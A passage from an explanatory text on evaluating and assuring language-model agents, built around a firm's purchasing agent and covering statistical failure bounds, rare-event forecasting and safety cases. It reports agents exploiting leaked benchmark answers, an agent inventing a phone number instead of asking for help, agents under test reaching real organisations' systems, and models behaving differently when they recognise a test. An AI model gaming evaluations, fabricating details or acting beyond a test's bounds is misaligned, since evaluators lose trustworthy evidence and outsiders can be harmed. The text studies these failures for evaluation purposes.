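The firm can test the check separately by giving it outcomes for which the firm already knows the correct verdict. An agent that does nothing should fail, and so should one that buys 40 boxes instead of 400. An agent that reaches the right result by an unusual route should pass. If two sellers offer the same terms, a check that requires one of them would wrongly fail an agent that bought from the other.

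Shortcuts can also inflate scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' logs and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Anthropic had to correct Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, after a better detector flagged further unintended solutions. For a version with several agents, Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran 11 flagged problems. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. A model that uses a leaked answer may therefore have been able to solve the problem without it, but only a second run can show this.

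### When a closed test turns out to be open

BrowseComp was not a closed test, because agents searched the real web, which contained some of the answers. An agent's actions can also have effects outside a test. In several incidents in 2026, agents under test reached the systems of real organisations, although the testers had assumed that the agents could affect only the test environment.

The assumption that a test's services are simulated is an environment assumption like any other, but if it is false, the test can harm people who never agreed to take part. If the agent also thinks a real service is simulated, it may do something there that it would otherwise avoid.

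*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined this possibility after a security incident at AISI in July 2026. The investigators ran several models in simulated environments and searched their reasoning for statements that the services were real or simulated. The reasoning of many models contained both, but statements that the services were real were more common for every model except GPT-6 Astra.

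The investigators caution that models may have behaved worse than they would in use if they recognised the simulation, or better if they recognised an alignment test. A tester cannot rely on an agent's caution to keep a test contained, because the agent may be wrong about what is real.

A mock payment service would not by itself isolate the purchasing test from the outside world. If the agent has a working email account and finds a real seller's address, it can order 400 boxes of gloves without paying for them. Before the first run, the firm should list every connection that leaves the test environment, block those it doesn't need, and confirm from inside the environment that the blocks work. During the run, a separate program should record the agent's outside contacts and stop the agent if it makes an unexpected one.

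### Testing in the open world

Some researchers deliberately leave the environment open. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of test in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. It typically takes place among live services and users. An agent works on one or a few long tasks, people help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the logs closely instead of relying on a score. No single feature is essential, so the definition includes some long tasks in closed environments, such as a model playing a Pokémon game.

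In the researchers' own experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They gave it a computer and the necessary accounts, and checked its progress every day. They rehearsed the process twice without submitting anything to Apple.

The agent built a breathing-exercise app, wrote a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was for building and submitting the app. The rest was for repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

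The agent succeeded, but only the logs showed that it had invented a phone number for a form instead of asking for help. They also showed that it had found, without prompting, a cheaper way to check for Apple's reply, and had cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, which Apple's reviewers either missed or accepted.

The researchers told the agent that they were testing it. They argue that evaluation awareness mainly threatens tests of a model's alignment, because an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knew about the test. This argument is reasonable for the main result, but not for all of the agent's behavior in the logs. The researchers also told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which they acknowledge may have encouraged it to invent the phone number.

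Testing in the open world removes much of the difference between the test and real use, but it makes the test harder to repeat. Apple may change its forms or reviewers, and later agents may find the published account of the experiment online. With so few runs, chance differences can be larger than differences between agents, so the test can't rank agents reliably. Help from people also makes it harder to judge what the agent did alone.

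Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a success would show, rehearsing, recording every intervention, monitoring the run as it happens, and publishing the logs and costs. Other researchers can then check the analysis even if they can't repeat the run.

The firm could try this by giving the purchasing agent a small budget to buy gloves from real sellers, while a person approves each payment. The firm might find problems that were not in the mock shop, such as a confusing order form or a seller who replies only by telephone. If an order went through, the firm would know that its agent can complete a real purchase. But an agent that fails half of its orders would still have an even chance of completing that one.

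## How much assurance does a passed set of environments give?

Suppose the firm runs 300 test orders and the agent handles every one correctly. The agent's failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure might not occur in 300 orders. But if the tests are a fair sample of real orders, the firm can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

### What 300 clean tests show

Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails an order. If the tests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in another, the agent passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

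(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 300, the bound is about 1%. An agent that fails more than 1% of orders would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. The probability that the rate is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how common such good agents are. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, so a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

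One failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the firm would need 473 tests with only one failure to bring it back to 1%. If the firm repairs the fault, it needs new orders for the retest. A clean rerun of the same 300 wouldn't count, because the developers now know what is in them.

The firm should compare its requirement with the upper bound on the failure rate rather than the observed rate. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support service whose serious failure rate must be below 2.5% of conversations. If tests find a rate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, they don't support accepting the service, but they don't prove that it is too unreliable either.

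The bound also assumes that the check catches every failure. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the bound applies only to detected failures, and the tester has to divide it by *s* to get a bound on the true failure rate. With a check that misses half of all failures, 300 clean tests give a bound of 2% instead of 1%. The bound also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, but an agent can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

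### When 300 runs count as 15

Building 300 environments takes a lot of work, so a tester may instead build 15 and run the agent 20 times in each, which also gives 300 runs. If the environment alone decides the outcome, all 20 runs in it will end the same way. The tester then has only 15 independent results, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%.

Chance usually plays some part as well. Suppose a share *q* of environments are troublesome, and the agent fails a share *r* of its runs in these and none elsewhere. The overall failure rate is *q* × *r*. A randomly drawn environment produces 20 clean runs with probability

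1 − *q* + *q*(1 − *r*)²⁰.

For 15 environments, the tester raises this to the 15th power and finds the *q* that makes the result 5%:

| Runs that fail in a troublesome environment | Highest plausible share of troublesome environments | Bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 18.1% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 18.3% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 99.4% | 1.0% |

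A tester who has seen no failures can't tell from the results which row applies. Without other evidence, such as how earlier versions of the agent failed, the cautious choice is the 18% bound. If the tester had run the agent once in each of 300 different environments, the bound would be 1% in every row. Repeated runs help find intermittent faults, but they can't replace new environments.

The calculation also requires the tester either to draw the environments at random from real use, or to draw them at random within classes and weight the results. If the tester picks the 15 environments by judgement, even good judgement, 18% is not a valid bound on the failure rate in use.

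Different environments can also share a cause of failure. Zhao points out that requests to a language model may share users, incidents, stored data or the state of a server, so 2,000 responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials. If one program simulates the sellers in all 300 test orders and never adds a fee to an invoice, all 300 tests miss any fault in how the agent handles added fees.

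Conversely, a language model may respond differently to tests that look identical to a person. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only a prompt's format changed the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. The wording and layout of test orders therefore need to vary as they do in real orders, and the tester needs evidence of how often each variation occurs.

### The share of use that no test covered

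So far, the tests have covered everything the agent will meet, which is impossible in an open environment. Let *u* be the share of real orders that fall outside the tested range, and let *b* be the bound on the failure rate inside it. In the worst case, the agent fails every order outside the range, so

total failure rate ≤ (1 − *u*) × *b* + *u*.

If *u* is 5% and *b* is 1%, the total is at most 5.95%. Ten times as many clean tests would lower *b* to 0.1%, but the upper limit on the total would fall only to about 5.1%. Even if the agent never failed inside the range, the limit would still be 5%.

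More tests inside the range can't remove *u* because they give the same results whatever happens outside it. An agent that fails every order involving customs and one that fails none will have identical records on orders without customs. Weighting the results doesn't help, since the tester has no customs results to weight.

The firm can lower the total in three other ways. It can extend the tests to customs orders, which moves them inside the range. It can stop the agent from taking orders outside the range. Or it can find a separate reason to expect fewer failures on those orders. For example, the proof about the payment gate rules out double payments for customs orders too, if its assumptions hold.

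A program that recognises unfamiliar orders and passes them to a person would also help. If it caught 80% of them, only 1% of all orders would be unfamiliar ones that the agent handled alone, and the bound would fall to about 2%. The firm would have to measure this catch rate on kinds of orders that the program's developers had never seen.

*u* is itself an estimate. If the firm uses 95% bounds for both *u* and *b*, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%, so the firm can claim only 90% confidence in the total.

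### Estimating how much is still unseen

Missing mass is the probability that the next situation is of a kind not yet observed. We can estimate it from how often new kinds appeared in the log, even though the log contains no examples of the kinds still missing.

Suppose the firm has a record of 1,000 independent tasks, each of which needed one type of tool, and 40 types appear exactly once. Now take one task out and treat it as the next task, with the other 999 as the past. Its tool type is new if no other task used it, which is true for exactly 40 of the 1,000 tasks. The estimated missing mass is therefore

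types seen exactly once / tasks observed = 40 / 1,000 = 4%.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a task can need several tools, the tester should count the tasks that used at least one type of tool that no other task used. Chance alone could change a count of 40 by about a dozen, so any estimate from 3% to 5% would be reasonable.

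If the agent's tests cover every tool type in the log, the firm can use 4% for *u*, which makes the bound on total failures about 5%. This bound assumes that the agent fails with every unseen type, which is probably too pessimistic. If the agent failed 20% of tasks with held-out tools in tests, and future tools were no harder, unseen types would add only 0.8 percentage points.

The firm can reduce the missing mass by observing more tasks, but not by repeating tests of familiar tools. As the log grows, the firm sees more types and can test the agent on each one. Progress may be slow if many types each turn up only once in several thousand tasks.

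The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. If the firm treats all payment tools as one type, it will find few types that appear only once, but a test with one payment tool may poorly predict how the agent handles another. If it treats each software version as a type, nearly every tool may be new. The right definition groups tools that the agent handles alike, but for a language model any such grouping is only a hypothesis.

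### Drift and partners who adapt

The Good-Turing argument works because each of the 1,000 tasks was equally likely to come last. This is no longer true if tools change over time. For example, if several suppliers moved to a new ordering system in June, and 30% of orders then needed a tool type that didn't exist in May, the estimate from the log before June would still be 4%.

The firm can look for such drift by splitting its log by date. If 25 types appear exactly once in the first 500 tasks, about 5% of later tasks should need a new type at first, and the share should fall as the list of known types grows. If 60 of the next 500 tasks (12%) need a type absent from the first 500, the estimate was far too low. The tasks must stay in their original order, because shuffling them would hide the drift.

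Failure rates can also change while the model stays the same. When Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in several releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the median change within a release was larger than the median change between releases. Updated instructions and other adjustments may explain some of this. New third-party tools can also change how people use a model. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same accuracy after a sudden change in what a model can do.

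Sellers who learn the agent's weaknesses also make the estimate unreliable, because a strategy that was absent from 1,000 past orders may appear in half of the next 100. Zhao therefore argues that claims about security need adversarial tests and worst-case reasoning as well as samples of ordinary use. A spending limit that the payment gate enforces is more useful to the firm here than any estimate of how common dishonest sellers are.

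### Why testing can't show extremely low failure rates

Even with a fixed program and a stable environment, some reliability targets are far beyond what tests can demonstrate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked this out at NASA for systems such as aircraft controls, where a typical target is one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours:

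| Copies under test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The test takes less time if the system acts rarely in use and testers can run it much faster. For a system that receives one input a day and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate a test time of 1.32 years instead of more than a million. The purchasing agent also acts rarely, but its tests are slow and expensive. To show that it fails on at most one order in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 independent tests with no failures. At $3.26 each, the median cost per task in Ndzomga's software-repair data, these would cost about $98,000. Showing a failure rate of at most one in a million would cost about $9.8 million.

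Even if developers repair each fault they find and project the improvement forward, reaching a strict reliability target can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli made such a projection with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

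Some repairs also help much more than others. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Fixing many faults found by a search is therefore little evidence of a low failure rate.

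Another idea is to have a second system check the first, but the second may overlook the mistakes that the first tends to make. If the purchasing agent makes a mistake in 1% of orders and a second language model overlooks 1% of mistakes, only one order in 10,000 should go wrong. That figure holds only if the second model catches the agent's mistakes as reliably as any others. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to running several separately written programs and taking a vote. The programs may fail together, and experiments can't rule this out at the very low failure rates where it matters.

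Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that combining tests with other evidence, such as models of a system's structure and records of good engineering practice, can support somewhat stronger reliability claims than tests alone, but not the most demanding ones. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such high reliability with statistical tests.

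### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A bound on the failure probability that can be adequate for a firm placing 1,000 orders a year would be useless to the company behind a popular language model. If a billion people run agents, even a failure with a probability of one in a billion can happen many times (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the probability of rare failures from far fewer runs.

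A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so a harmful request that it refuses in a test can still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

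Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more requests:

1. Estimate the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour, and keep the ten highest values.
2. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Plot each score against ln *n*, where one request in *n* has a score at least that high. The theory of extreme values suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line.
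4. Extend the line to a larger *n*.

Suppose the probability of failure is at least one in a million for one request in 100, and at least one in 10,000 for one request in 1,000. The line then predicts a failure probability of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no failure.

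Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed answer, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers.

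They also tested whether some instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The predicted probability was off by 5 percentage points on average. A developer most needs a forecast when none of the test instructions has made the unwanted answer the more likely one, and in those cases the average error rose to 14 points.

The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword requests without trying to get around the safeguards, and even this often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

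The first step of the forecast also takes a lot of computation, because measuring a tiny probability by brute force requires thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by applying importance sampling, described earlier for test environments, to the model's answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then use the weights to correct for the change. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, where brute force would need 10 to 20 times as many answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on single replies. The purchasing agent's run has many steps, and each multiplies the weight by another factor, so the weights could vary enormously.

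*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that the estimate can fall far too low if the altered model rarely produces one important kind of failure, even if it often fails in other ways. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) says that a related method, which searches for inputs that trigger a given event, often finds none for the rarest events and so gives an estimate of zero. The paper proposes a scoring rule for estimators that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety decisions.

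Other methods need no access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a tester could keep the tenth of prompts that produce the longest answers, generate variations whose answers are at least as long, and again keep the tenth with the longest answers. After three rounds, the tester has reached the 0.1% of prompts with the longest answers. If a fifth of the next batch exceeds the chosen length limit, the estimated probability of exceeding it is 0.1% × 20% = 0.02%.

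This works for answer length because some answers are closer to the limit than others. It is harder to measure how close an agent came to paying twice. The probabilities also apply to prompts that a program generated from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues state that these probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. The firm cannot use any of these methods to find out how often a new kind of seller will appear.

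### Known and unknown hazards

Carmakers face a similar mixture of measurable and unmeasured risk. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that road vehicles can cause even when no part is broken, for example because a camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. It divides driving situations into four areas, which also fit the purchasing agent:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
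|---|---|---|
| Known | A payment reply goes missing while the ledger is out of date | A seller replies late but before the deadline |
| Unknown | A seller uses an untested strategy that makes the agent overpay | The agent finds a new parcel tracker and uses it correctly |

Developers can make known hazardous situations less dangerous by improving the system or restricting where it operates. They look for unknown ones through varied tests and experience on the road, and then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

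For the purchasing agent, a search for atypical environments can move situations from the unknown row to the known one. The Good-Turing estimate roughly estimates the size of the whole unknown row, but not the size of each of its two cells. The bound (1 − *u*) × *b* + *u* is so high because it treats every unknown situation as a failure.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

The firm now has a proof about payments, a statistical bound for familiar orders and a rough estimate of what it hasn't seen. A safety case connects them in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A language-model agent needs several kinds of evidence because, according to Dantas and colleagues, no existing system gives a formally grounded guarantee for whole tasks.

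*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical systems, recommends that the main claim name the exact version of the system, its tasks, its tools and the level of risk that counts as acceptable. It also warns against simply pooling evidence that may share a cause of failure or apply under different conditions. The purchasing agent's case might contain these parts:

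| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | When to restrict or retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order is paid twice | Proof about the payment gate | The gate is the only route to the money, and the payment service honours its keys | A duplicate appears in the bank statement, or the firm adds a payment method |
| At most 1% of familiar orders fail | 300 clean, independent tests | Real orders resemble the tested ones, and the agent is unchanged | The firm changes the model, its instructions or its tools |
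| At most 5% of orders need an unseen tool type | Good-Turing estimate from the log, with a margin | New types keep appearing at the same rate | New types exceed 5% of orders in a month |
| The first stage can spend at most 50,000 euros | Limits in the payment gate | Nobody changes the limits | Someone requests a higher limit |

The last claim comes from a limit on use. Suppose the firm first allows 100 orders of at most 500 euros each. If at most 6% fail and each failure wastes the full price, the expected loss is at most 3,000 euros. If the 6% is wrong, perhaps because one dishonest seller finds a weakness that works every time, the loss still can't exceed 50,000 euros. A weak statistical bound may therefore be good enough for a small first stage but not for unrestricted use.

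In a staged release, the firm raises the limits only after the agent has performed well at the current ones. If a person approves each of the first 100 orders, the firm should count every mistake that person catches as the agent's failure. If there are no failures in 100 orders, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, and with none in 1,000 it is about 0.3%. Because these orders come from real use, many of the doubts about simulators don't apply. But each stage has to last long enough for the firm to discover failures, since a seller may add a fee to an invoice that arrives a month later.

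Evidence from one stage only partly carries over to the next. Sellers may not think a 500-euro order is worth cheating on, and orders of up to 5,000 euros never go through the approval step that larger ones need. The firm should also decide in advance how many orders each stage needs. If it checks the results every day and moves on as soon as they look favourable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

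Changes other than a new language model should also trigger retesting. Zhao includes changes to the instructions, the stored data, the filters, the mix of users and the check that decides what counts as a failure. Some changes can happen without the firm's knowledge, for example when a provider updates a tool, so the firm also needs the checks that test its assumptions during use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists operational logs and drift reports among the kinds of evidence a safety case can use.

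### Do safety cases conceal doubt?

Critics argue that a safety case encourages its authors to collect reasons for a conclusion they have already reached. They know that managers want to release the product, and a long document with many diagrams can make a weak step in the argument hard to find. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, in which 14 people died, found that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

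A reader may also place too much confidence in a safety case that depends on several well-supported claims. If each of five claims has a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all five are true is only 77% if they are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they are not.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related criticism of safety cases for advanced AI. It argues that alignment work often uses safety cases to justify a finished system and gives too little attention to their role in reducing hazards throughout a system's life. If developers write a safety case just before release, it comes too late to influence the design. The payment gate, for example, would be much harder to add once the agent had direct access to the firm's bank account.

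Supporters of safety cases reply that the doubts exist whether or not anyone writes them down, and that a written argument gives a reviewer something specific to attack. Some methods require authors to record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) records them in a trial case about a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The claim in that trial is that a convincing case would be possible after further work, not that the agent is already safe to deploy, and the decision to be made is whether to fund that work.

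For the purchasing agent, a defeater of the first claim might be that the agent can also pay with a bank card saved in its browser. The claim remains open until the firm finds out whether this is true. Zhao likewise accepts that the right conclusion is sometimes that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

This reply is convincing only if someone has both a reason to look for defeaters and the power to stop the release. If the author of the case also decides which doubts to record, the Nimrod problem can recur. An independent reviewer could write a case that the agent is not safe enough, and the firm could publish both cases. Both could still miss doubts that nobody has thought of, so the firm still needs limits on what the agent can spend.
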